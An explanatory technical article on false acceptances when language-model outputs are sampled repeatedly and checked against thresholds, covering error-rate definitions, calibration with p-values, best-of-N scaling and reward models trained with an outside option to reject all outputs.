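# Adaptive, calibrated acceptance thresholds for controlling false acceptances in repeated sampling

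## What counts as a false acceptance?

Repeated sampling is a way to get better results from a generative model by running it several times on the same prompt and keeping one of the outputs. Large language models generate text partly at random, so a model that gets a programming task wrong on its first attempt may get it right on its fourth. To tell right attempts from wrong ones, the system usually relies on an automatic check that scores each output, and it returns an output once its score exceeds an acceptance threshold. But the check makes mistakes, and a false acceptance happens when the system returns an output that passed the threshold but is not good enough.

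### The sampling loop

In programming, both the quick check and the true standard can consist of tests. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, took short Python exercises from the MBPP+ benchmark and kept 100 tests for each. Their system could run 30 of these on every program the model wrote, while the other 70 stayed hidden until the final evaluation.

In the simplest loop for such a task, the model writes a program, the first candidate. The system runs the 30 visible tests, and the share that the program passes is its score. The system then compares the score with the threshold, and each such comparison is one look. If the score is high enough, the system returns the program and stops. Otherwise it samples another program, sometimes after showing the model which tests failed, and continues until it reaches its budget, which was ten programs in Cho and Sun's study.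 If no program has scored high enough by then, the system abstains. Abstaining can mean returning nothing or passing the prompt to a person. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that hands a query to a human agent when none of its replies would satisfy the customer.

A candidate is acceptable if it meets the true standard, which here means passing all 70 hidden tests. Candidates can score high for a whole run without any of them meeting that standard. Cho and Sun describe a run on an exercise that asks for a function to check whether a list of words follows a given pattern, so that "red, green, green" matches "a, b, b". The score was 0.967 (29 of the 30 visible tests) at all ten steps, but no program was correct. Any threshold below that score would have led to a false acceptance at the first step.

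Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, read ten programs that had passed a basic set of tests and failed a longer one. One program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list, but it also turned fractions into whole numbers. The basic tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed them. Another program broke on an empty list, and a third hit the time limit on large inputs.

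Whether the slow program is wrong depends on what the user needs, and some cases are even less clear. Stroebl and colleagues also mention programs that failed because they raised an error on an empty list when the tests expected an empty list back, though the task description was arguably unclear on this point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) similarly notes that in mathematics, a correct final answer based on faulty reasoning is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but a success if only the answer mattered. A false acceptance rate therefore means little until someone has defined what counts as correct.

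### Ranking and accepting

The score can come from several kinds of verifier, meaning anything that checks a candidate. Gupta and Joshi distinguish programs that compare an answer with a reference answer, programs that execute the output (unit tests or a proof checker), and language models used as judges. A reward model is similar. Developers typically train it on people's choices between pairs of outputs. It can then score a single output, but that score is mainly meaningful in comparison with the scores of other outputs.

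Stroebl and colleagues separate ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own. Such numbers can be used for either. The standard form of ranking is best-of-N, which samples N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Plain best-of-N always returns something, so if all N candidates are bad, the user gets the least bad one. Rho and Lee set out to fix this failure. Adding a threshold lets the system refuse all the candidates.

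*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 64 programs per task and returned the one that did best on tests written by a model. With one small coding model and unaltered task descriptions, this method returned a wrong program on about 18% of the tasks in the HumanEval+ benchmark. On 12.4% of the tasks, the 64 samples included a correct program that better ranking could have found. The remaining errors were on the 5.5% of tasks where all 64 programs were wrong, so only abstaining would have avoided them.

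A verifier can also err by rejecting a good candidate, but this matters less in a loop because the system samples again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) says that rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision". They can still leave the user without an answer if the budget runs out first. A false acceptance ends the run, so no later attempt can repair it. In a small study by Rykhtik, *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), two models attempted 72 programming tasks under public checks, and hidden tests determined whether the programs were correct. The public checks rejected 95 programs, all of them wrong, and accepted 131, of which 36 were wrong.

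### Four error rates

There are at least four ways to calculate how often a system accepts a wrong output, depending on the denominator. Suppose a coding assistant receives 100 tasks, writes up to ten programs for each, and returns the first that passes all the visible tests. On the 80 tasks it can solve, it returns 75 correct programs and 3 wrong ones, and abstains twice. On the 20 it can't solve, it returns 9 wrong programs and abstains 11 times. Across all 100 tasks, it tests 300 wrong programs, and 12 of them pass.

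| Rate | Count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate per candidate | 12 of 300 wrong programs tested | 4% |
| False acceptance rate per run | 12 of 100 runs | 12% |
| Acceptance rate on tasks beyond the system | 9 of 20 such tasks | 45% |
| Error among accepted outputs | 12 of 87 programs returned | 14% |

The false positive rate per candidate is the chance that a single unacceptable candidate passes. It depends on the check, the threshold and the mix of candidates, but not on how many candidates the system draws. In Rykhtik's data, 25 of 64 wrong programs passed for one model and 11 of 67 for the other.

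The false acceptance rate per run is the chance that a run on one prompt returns a bad output to the user. It can be much higher than the rate per candidate, since every extra sample gives a bad output another chance to pass. It equals the share of runs that return an output multiplied by the error rate among accepted outputs, so 87% times 14% gives the 12% in the table. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, similarly splits the chance of success into the chance that the verifier accepts an output and the chance that an accepted output is correct. A system can therefore lower its false acceptance rate per run just by abstaining more often, without making its answers any more trustworthy.

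On tasks the system cannot solve, every acceptance is an error, so the acceptance rate on those tasks shows the worst case. It can be much higher than the other error rates. Cho and Sun tested a rule that returns a program as soon as the model's average uncertainty about its own words is low enough. The model failed to solve 30 of 178 tasks within ten attempts, and the rule still returned a program on 23 of those. On the other 148 tasks it returned 116 programs, 14 of them wrong. The rule therefore had an acceptance rate of 77% on unsolved tasks, an error rate of 27% among accepted outputs, and a false acceptance rate of 21% per run.

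The error among accepted outputs is the probability that an answer the system returns is wrong. Cho and Sun call this the most user-facing measure of reliability, but they mostly don't bound it directly, because the returned outputs are an unrepresentative sample of all those generated. The system decides when to stop based on its own earlier scores, without information about whether any candidate is correct. The acceptance rate on tasks the system cannot solve is easier to bound, because doing so requires knowing only how failures score.

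The two are connected, and Cho and Sun work out how. Let π be the share of tasks beyond the system, α an upper limit on the acceptance rate for those tasks, and β the acceptance rate on the rest. Among accepted outputs, the share that comes from tasks beyond the system is then at most

πα / (πα + (1 − π)β).

With α at 10% and β at 80%, 3% of accepted outputs come from tasks beyond the system if one task in five is beyond it, and 33% do if four in five are. The share a user sees therefore depends on the mix of tasks, even when α stays the same. These figures don't include wrong outputs accepted on tasks within the system's reach.

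Guarantees that hold on average over all items have a similar weakness, because the errors can be concentrated in the small group of items that people would act on. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) gives an example in which a method covers the truth for 90% of all items, as guaranteed, but about 80% of the items it selects as promising are false discoveries.

In some settings, one can bound the error among accepted outputs directly. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) does this for batches of prompts, such as a set of X-ray scans with one machine-written report each. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unacceptable reports among those selected, and the remaining scans can go to human experts. The procedure starts from one finished output per prompt. Bounding the error is harder in a loop that decides after every candidate whether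 to continue.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and calibration sets

Most methods for setting thresholds borrow from hypothesis testing. A tester starts with a null hypothesis, a claim to keep unless the evidence against it is strong. Here the null hypothesis is that the output is unacceptable. Accepting the output means rejecting this hypothesis, and a false acceptance means rejecting it when it is true.

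The p-value is the chance of a score at least this high if the null is true and the output is unacceptable. Because the model and the verifier are black boxes, this chance can't be derived from theory and must be estimated from a calibration set of prompts with labelled outputs, kept apart from training. Cho and Sun collected 170 wrong programs, of which 24 had passed all 30 visible tests. For a new program that also passes all 30, they add one to both counts, so that the p-value is never zero, and get 25/171, or about 0.146. A program that passes 29 of the 30 tests gets 0.216. If the tolerance for error is 10%, even a perfect score on a single sample is not enough for acceptance. This is partly because they kept only the higher-scoring failures, to make the comparison stricter.

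The choice of denominator determines which error rate is controlled. Gui and colleagues also count the unacceptable outputs that score at least as high as the new one, but they divide by the size of the whole calibration set, including good outputs. If Cho and Sun's 24 deceptive programs had belonged to a calibration set of 1,000 outputs, this formula would give 25/1,001, or 2.5%. Both formulas are valid. Dividing by all outputs limits the chance that an output is both unacceptable and accepted, which is the false acceptance rate per run when each run has a single candidate. The false positive rate per candidate is the chance that an unacceptable output is accepted, and dividing by failures alone limits it. Both approaches require the new prompts to resemble the calibration prompts closely enough. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the items would not change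 their joint distribution. Cho and Sun instead assume that new failures tend to score no higher than the stored ones.

Another null hypothesis in use is that the system cannot solve the task. Cho and Sun choose it because a single hypothesis then covers the whole run, however many candidates the run contains. The drawback is that a wrong program no longer counts as an error if the system could have solved the task with more attempts. Of the 37 wrong programs that the uncertainty rule returned, 14 were for tasks that the model solved at some point in its ten attempts, so a limit on acceptances under this null would not have applied to those 14.

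Some papers limit false rejections instead of false acceptances. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) monitors an AI agent while it works through a task and stops it when failure looks likely. Its null hypothesis is that the final output will be correct, and it limits the "false alarm rate", the chance of flagging a run that would have succeeded. A false alarm rate of 5% means that the monitor wrongly flags at most one good run in twenty, but it doesn't limit how many bad outputs are accepted. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero and accepts everything. The two errors are easy to confuse because a "false positive" is a bad output accepted when the test looks for good outputs, but a good output rejected when it looks for failures. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the null and alternative hypotheses and apply the same technique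 to limit the chance of missing a bad run.

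## Why do false acceptances become more likely as more outputs are sampled?

The risk of a false acceptance grows with the number of samples. How fast it grows depends on how often the model produces acceptable candidates, the rates at which the check passes acceptable and unacceptable candidates, and which passing candidate the system returns. Returning the first candidate that passes is the simplest rule to analyse.

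### Returning the first candidate that passes

For a given prompt, let *a* be the share of the model's candidates that are acceptable. Let *t* be the chance that an acceptable candidate passes, and *f* the chance that an unacceptable one does. A single candidate then passes with probability

p = at + (1 − a)f.

A run ends in a false acceptance at draw k if the first k − 1 candidates fail and the next one is unacceptable but passes. If the draws are independent, this has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × (1 − a)f. Adding these up over N draws gives the false acceptance rate for the run:

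[(1 − a)f / p] × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

The first factor is the chance that a passing candidate is unacceptable, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes within N draws. Iyengar derives the matching formula for correct answers, with *at* in place of (1 − *a*)*f*, for a system that draws all N candidates and then picks at random among those that passed. Picking this way gives the same probabilities as taking the first one that passes.

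For example, 1% of the candidates for a hard prompt might be acceptable, and a check might pass 90% of acceptable candidates and 2% of unacceptable ones.

| Budget N | Returns an unacceptable output | Returns an acceptable output | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| 8 | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| 32 | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| 100 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% |

On this prompt, unacceptable candidates outnumber acceptable ones by 99 to 1. Even though the check rejects 98% of unacceptable candidates, about two of them pass for every acceptable one that does. Extra samples turn abstentions into answers, and 69% of those answers are wrong. If the model can't produce an acceptable candidate (*a* = 0), the false acceptance rate is 48% at N = 32 and approaches 100% as N grows.

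### Prompts of mixed difficulty

By contrast, the error rate among accepted outputs on a single prompt is (1 − *a*)*f*/*p*, which doesn't depend on N. On the hard prompt above, an accepted output has a 69% chance of being wrong whether it was the first candidate or the hundredth.

When prompts vary in difficulty, however, outputs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose half of a system's prompts are like the hard one, while on the other half 50% of candidates are acceptable, and the system uses the same check for both. On the easier prompts, about 2% of accepted outputs are wrong. Most outputs accepted on the first attempt come from these prompts, so 6% of all first-attempt acceptances are wrong. This rises to 29% on the fifth attempt and 64% on the tenth, because by then the system has already answered nearly all the easier prompts. Raising the budget from 1 to 32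 attempts per prompt therefore raises the overall error rate among accepted outputs from 6% to 27%, although the error rate on each prompt stays the same.

Difficulty can vary about this much in real tasks. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Calculating from each problem's measured solve rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

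Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, tested whether late acceptances in mathematics are worse. They had the model Qwen3-8B attempt each problem up to eight times, and their verifier accepted a solution if its final answer matched the reference. Three mathematics PhDs then re-marked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group each solution came from.

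| When the first accepted solution appeared | Accepted solutions that the experts rejected |
|---|---|
| In the first two attempts, with one passing and one failing | 28% |
| In attempts 3–4 | 35% |
| In attempts 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is less likely to be. Two language models that marked 1,000 solutions per group had lower rejection rates in the same order, with the stricter model rejecting 12%, 18% and 24%. Since the final answers matched the reference, most of the rejected solutions presumably had faulty or missing reasoning. They are false acceptances only if acceptance requires sound reasoning.

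Rao and colleagues also prove a version of this trend. They assume that *f* is the same for every problem and that, before any attempts, all values of *a* are equally likely. Each failed attempt then makes a low *a* more probable, so the expected chance that the first accepted solution is wrong rises with the number of failures before it. They are concerned with training data, because a developer who samples more per problem adds these late, less reliable solutions to the training set. The same reasoning applies to a system that returns them to users.

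### Adding up the risk over many looks

The union bound is a cruder calculation that requires neither *a* nor independent draws. It states that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each look has at most a 2% chance of a false acceptance, 32 looks have at most a 64% chance. The exact figure for the hard prompt was 42%. The bound is loose here because a run stops as soon as anything passes, so many of the later looks never happen.

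*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) applies this bound to robot planning. A planner proposes plans and checks each one with an imperfect verifier until the verifier accepts one or the budget runs out. The chance of returning an invalid plan is at most the number of queries times the verifier's false positive rate. The paper also gives a tighter bound, which weights each query by the chance that the run reaches it and the proposed plan is invalid. When the rates are constant, this tighter bound equals the exact formula above.

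Soh and Lim pair this with a bound on abstention, which falls as the number of looks grows. A designer therefore needs enough looks to find an acceptable candidate, but not so many that the risk of a false acceptance becomes too high. For the hard prompt, it takes 255 looks to bring the abstention bound below 10%. To keep the union bound over those looks below 5%, the check may pass at most 0.02% of unacceptable candidates, a hundred times stricter than the original check, while still passing 90% of acceptable ones. On long robot tasks, the share of valid plans can start out exponentially small, and then no realistic verifier is strict enough. Soh and Lim conclude that the planner has to use the verifier's feedback to propose better plans, so that the valid share multiplies from round to round.

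The proof assumes that any invalid plan has at most a fixed, small probability of passing, whatever happened earlier in the run. A fixed test suite doesn't fit this assumption, because it passes certain wrong programs every time. The union bound still applies, but *f* must then be an average over the wrong programs the model is likely to write next, and that average may change as the model revises its work.

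The union bound limits the risk from above, and Cho and Sun prove a limit from below. They consider a system that computes a p-value at every step and accepts once it falls to a fixed level, such as 5%. Suppose that the task is beyond the system and that the chance of passing at step i is at least c_i, whatever happened before. The chance that the system has accepted something by step T is then at least

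1 − exp(−(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T)).

If every step has a 5% chance, this comes to 39% after ten steps and 95% after sixty. If the sum of the chances at each step grows without limit, the system is certain to accept a wrong output eventually. Cho and Sun compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps testing the data until some result looks significant.

The result depends on each step bringing a new chance of error. If the model keeps submitting the same failing program to the same tests, the later checks add no risk. A false acceptance is also not certain if the chance of error shrinks fast enough at each step for the sum of these chances to stay finite. Thresholds that rise with the number of checks are based on this idea.

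### The ceiling on accuracy

Because some of the accepted outputs are wrong, unlimited sampling can't bring accuracy to 100%. On one prompt, the chance of returning an acceptable output can't exceed *at*/*p*, which was 31% in the example. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit for several language models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They used each benchmark's basic tests as the check and its longer set as the true standard. For some of the weaker models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no amount of resampling would have let them match it.

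They then looked for the best limit on the number of attempts when wrong programs do harm. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and abstaining earned nothing. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task and replayed the search 1,000 times in random order. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. If the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero. These figures include no penalty for computation.

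The optimal number of draws is small because tasks vary in difficulty. On a single prompt, every extra draw adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the system should either keep drawing or not try at all, depending on whether that proportion is acceptable. But Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model. The first few attempts solved the easy ones, and after that most of the answers that passed were wrong. A system that could recognise the hard tasks in advance would have no reason to stop early on the others.

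The numbers are dated, since they describe models from 2024 on simple exercises. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers couldn't say why.

Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which pass the tests are more often wrong when a weaker model wrote them. Iyengar, using the same kind of data, later found that wrong programs are more likely to pass when a stronger model wrote them: 1.5% of wrong programs passed for Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% for GPT-4o. These findings can both be true because the first is a share of passing programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the weaker one 10%, and that all correct programs pass.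 Then about 3% of the stronger model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weaker model's, because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. On the tasks the stronger model can't solve, however, a high *f* makes repeated sampling especially risky.

When few outputs are sampled, the ceiling hardly matters. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce the chance of returning a correct answer by at most N times the average *f*. If the average is 0.1%, the loss with ten samples is at most one percentage point.

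### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N with a threshold compares all N candidates before it returns one, so a later candidate can replace an earlier one. This can turn a correct answer into a false acceptance, or the reverse.

Rho and Lee argue that on hard prompts the false acceptance rate of best-of-N grows with N. They first consider adding an unacceptable candidate to the pool while keeping the number of acceptable ones fixed. If the winner was already a false acceptance, the new one can only replace it by scoring higher, which is also a false acceptance, so the risk never falls. A larger N also makes the pool more likely to contain acceptable candidates, which lowers the risk, but they argue that such candidates are so rare on a hard prompt that this effect is negligible.

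The first step is sound, but the second fails once N is large enough. On a hard prompt, the pool usually contains no acceptable candidates. Adding another unacceptable candidate to such a pool creates a false acceptance only if it passes and none of the earlier ones did, which has probability *f*(1 − *f*)^N. With *f* at 2%, this probability drops to 0.3% by N = 100, because most pools already contain an unacceptable candidate that passes, while the chance that the next candidate is acceptable stays at 1%. The false acceptance rate starts to fall once an extra candidate is more likely to replace a false acceptance with an acceptable output than to create a new one. Rho and Lee restrict their claim to values of N that are not too large, but they don't work out the limit.

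That depends on how acceptable and unacceptable candidates rank once both have passed. The next table gives the false acceptance rate for the same hard prompt in two extreme cases, with random ranking in between.

| Budget N | Acceptable ones always rank first | Ranking is random | Unacceptable ones always rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 8 | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| 32 | 36% | 42% | 47% |
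| 200 | 16% | 69% | 98% |

Even with perfect ranking, the rate climbs to 41% at about N = 58 before declining. At the budgets Rho and Lee used, up to 32, the values in all three columns rise. If the model never produces an acceptable candidate, the rate never falls.

Rho and Lee's experiment is consistent with this argument. A small language model continued the openings of film reviews, and a continuation was acceptable if a separate sentiment classifier rated it as positive. They counted 104 false acceptances with one sample per prompt and 210 with 32, while the average quality of the chosen continuations improved. However, they also report that 88% of the accepted outputs at N = 32 were acceptable. With 210 errors, that would imply about 1,750 accepted outputs, which is more than the 1,000 prompts they report using. The doubling is therefore more trustworthy than any rate calculated from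 these counts. The prompts weren't selected for being hard, so the experiment doesn't isolate the case that the argument is about.

Real scores lie between the extremes in the table, and the ranking can change as N grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the group with the better average score usually wins. With many samples, both maxima lie far into the upper tails of their distributions, and the group with the heavier tail wins.

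Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with means μ_c for correct and μ_w for wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first improves with N and then declines towards zero. The turning point is roughly

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, accuracy starts to fall at about seven samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it starts to fall at about 3,000. The formula is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the estimated standard deviations. It also ignores how rare correct answers are, and rarer correct answers would make accuracy fall sooner. If both groups have the same standard deviation and correct answers have the higher mean, accuracy keeps rising towards 100%.

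Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 stored answers for each, scored by six reward models. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination leads accuracy to decline at large N. In some settings, accuracy did rise and then fall as N increased. They measured plain best-of-N, which never abstains, but a fixed threshold wouldn't prevent the decline because the wrong answers selected at large N have extremely high scores.

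Scores with a maximum value, such as the share of tests passed, behave differently because candidates tie at the top. Iyengar shows that the accuracy of best-of-N then approaches the share of correct answers among candidates with the top score. Whether choosing the highest score beats choosing any passing candidate depends on the task. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that language-model judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge (46–49%).

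Researchers can control the verifier's errors in robot experiments. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm sampled up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A second simulation predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers made this second simulation inaccurate by adding noise to the predicted positions of objects, or by making the arm in it respond too strongly or too weakly.

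In one group of tasks, the robot worked near simulated human hands, and the predictions exaggerated how strongly its arm responded. It completed 82% of episodes safely at N = 30 but only 70% at N = 75, and safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure is based on 50 episodes, so differences this large could be due to chance, and the researchers chose to show groups with a strong effect.

More samples still helped on average across all 60 task cases and the three kinds of error. Between N = 1 and N = 75, safe completion rose from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed verifiers and to 49.8% with a perfect one, so the errors eliminated about half of the gain. They eliminated a larger share of the reduction in safety violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

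Khattar and colleagues also counted false acceptances, which here are chosen actions that the verifier predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule. To compare values of N fairly, they reused stored candidates from the same moments in the task. From the actions predicted to be safe, they chose the one with the most predicted progress. With noisy object positions, the number of false acceptances rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Part of this increase may come from moments when none of the first five candidates was predicted to be safe, so the rule chose nothing at N = 5 but accepted an action from a larger sample.

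## How can a score say that an output is good enough, not just better than another?

A threshold works only if a given score means about the same thing on every prompt. Most reward models don't produce such scores, because developers train the models on people's choices between two outputs for the same prompt.

### The missing zero

The usual training method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output y for a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that people prefer output A to output B with probability

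σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, people should prefer A 88% of the time. The same is true if the scores are 103 and 101, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that adding any function C(x) of the prompt to the scores leaves the reward model's fit to the data unchanged. Suppose good and bad answers to a history question score about 4 and 2, while good and bad answers to a coding question score about 1 and −1. A threshold of 1.5 then accepts the bad history answers and rejects the good code. More comparisons between answers to the same prompt wouldn't fix this. *ResponseRank*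 (2025) makes the same point about whole domains. If people only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with code.

A developer can train a reward model so that zero has a set place on its scale. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, so that scores from several reward models can be combined. But this puts zero about halfway between the two outputs' scores, so the better of two terrible answers still tends to score above zero.

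In practice, the offsets between prompts aren't completely arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Three of the models were trained on pairs of responses and three on ratings of single responses. When all the responses were pooled, the 30% with the highest scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's estimated average score before selection lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the offsets contained some information about quality. The loss was largest for two of the models trained on pairs.

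A fixed threshold still transferred poorly. When the researchers set it to keep 30% of responses in one half of the data, it kept 26–35% in the other half, but 46–60% in a related dataset for five of the six models. Part of the increase may be legitimate, since the responses in the related dataset may be better.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a calibration step that converts scores into probabilities. However, a single conversion curve can't remove an offset that varies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried corrections based on each prompt's average score, but none clearly improved on the raw scores.

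### Letting people reject every output

Rho and Lee instead change the question that labellers answer. A labeller sees J outputs for a prompt and either picks one or rejects them all. Economists call rejecting them all an outside option, like a shopper leaving without buying anything.

In their model, each output has a fixed value to labellers plus random noise, which follows a Gumbel distribution (roughly bell-shaped, with a longer upper tail). Rejecting everything also has a value, C(x), which represents how demanding labellers are on that prompt. The labeller takes whichever option has the highest total. Rho and Lee define the score R of an output as its fixed value minus C(x), so that rejection always scores zero. The probability of choosing output i is then

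P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J)).

This is a multinomial logit. The 1 in the denominator is e^0, the term for rejection, so the probability that labellers reject everything is 1 divided by the same denominator.

Training maximises the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all recorded choices of

R_chosen − log(1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J)).

When the labeller rejects every output, R_chosen is zero, and training can make that choice more probable only by lowering the outputs' scores. A Bradley–Terry model never receives this signal.

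Suppose a labeller sees output A with a score of 1 and output B with a score of −0.5. The next table also shows what happens if both scores are one point higher.

| Choice | Scores 1 and −0.5 | Scores 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63% | 74% |
| B | 14% | 16% |
| Reject both | 23% | 10% |
| A, among labellers who choose an output | 82% | 82% |

Pairwise data contain only the last row, which is the same in both cases. The rejections reveal the difference. Dividing the probability of choosing an output by the probability of rejecting everything leaves e^R, so

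R_i = log P(i) − log P(reject).

The score is therefore the log-odds of preferring the output to nothing. For A, 63% divided by 23% is about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

Because C(x) varies with the prompt, a score of zero can represent different levels of quality for different prompts. Labellers may demand more of a factual answer than of a story, for example. But they are equally likely to reject an output with that score whatever the prompt. In theory, choice data determine these scores uniquely, but that requires many choices for each prompt. In Rho and Lee's experiment, each training prompt came with a single choice, so the reward model had to learn how demanding labellers are from other, similar prompts.

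### How strict a score of zero is

A labeller who sees a single output with a score of zero has a 50% chance of rejecting it. Rho and Lee treat every output above zero as acceptable, although they use higher thresholds when reliability matters and the system draws many samples. A 50% chance of rejection is a weak standard for medical or legal advice. An acceptance rate of 95% requires a score of 2.9, and 99% requires 4.6.

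Scores as high as 2.9 may not exist. Rho and Lee simulated their labellers by taking a sentiment classifier's rating, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and adding Gumbel noise. These labellers would reject even a continuation with the best possible rating 27% of the time, so a correct reward model would never give it a score of 2.9. A strict threshold is usable only if labellers agree strongly about the best outputs. Even strong agreement doesn't prove that an output is correct, since a persuasive wrong answer can also score highly.

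To measure false acceptances, Rho and Lee also need to know which outputs were acceptable, which they infer from the labeller's choices. A chosen output counts as acceptable, and the outputs it was chosen over get no label, since they might have been acceptable too. If the labeller rejected everything, all the outputs count as unacceptable.

These labels are noisy. In the example above, B counts as acceptable in 14% of cases despite its negative score, and A counts as unacceptable in 23% despite its positive one. When A does get a label, it is "unacceptable" 27% of the time. A perfect reward model with a threshold of zero would always accept A, so the evaluation would record a false acceptance for each of those labels. Rho and Lee acknowledge that a single choice is only a proxy for the average preference they want to measure.

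### What moves the zero

Developers often rebalance training data when one category is much more common than the others. Here, that shifts every score. Let Q_i and Q_0 be the original shares of choices that went to output i and to rejection, and H_i and H_0 the shares after rebalancing. Citing a result that Manski and Lerman published in 1977, Rho and Lee give the distorted score as

R′ = R + log(H_i/Q_i) − log(H_0/Q_0).

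For example, labellers might reject both outputs 60% of the time and choose each one 20% of the time. If the developer discards rejections until all three choices are equally common, every score rises by log 3, or about 1.1. An output that now scores zero has only a 25% chance of acceptance when shown alone. If rejections were rare to begin with, rebalancing would instead make zero too strict a threshold. A developer who knew the original shares could in principle subtract the shift, but Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing. They treat a high share of rejections as a sign that the model writing the outputs needs improvement.

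The logit can also misplace the zero when outputs are similar, because it assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available (independence of irrelevant alternatives). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the options are guesses at a person's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices. Adding "feline" as a third option should leave "dog" at a half, but the logit reduces it to a third.

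The same thing can happen with rejections. Suppose labellers would accept an output half the time if they saw it alone, so its true score is zero. If they see two near-copies of it, they still reject both half the time, but the logit model predicts that they will do so only a third of the time. To fit the data, training lowers both scores to about −0.7. With four near-copies, the scores fall to about −1.4. This error makes the system too cautious, but its size depends on how similar the outputs are, which can vary between prompts.

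Training on comparisons can also reverse rankings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on sets of four answers to a factual question, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's more informative answers, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher, because the majority split its choices among three similar options. If 70% of annotators prefer the informative answers and split evenly among them, each gets about 23% of the choices, while GPT-3.5's short answer gets 30%.

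Rho and Lee say the independence assumption is a tolerable approximation, but that tasks with correlated outputs need a more complex noise model. Showing labellers one output at a time also avoids the problem. The formula then reduces to P(accept) = σ(R), which is ordinary logistic regression on accept/reject labels.

### Other absolute standards

Some existing datasets almost contain an outside option. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) let annotators mark a pair of responses as "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, but excluded these annotations. The follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), removed a pair if even one annotator had marked it this way. In the formula for rebalancing, removing every rejection makes H_0 zero, so the shift is infinite and the scores lose their zero point. Keeping the label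 would restore a zero point, but a low one, since annotators would still pick a winner between two mediocre answers.

Ratings of single outputs provide a direct but coarse standard for whether an output is good enough. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

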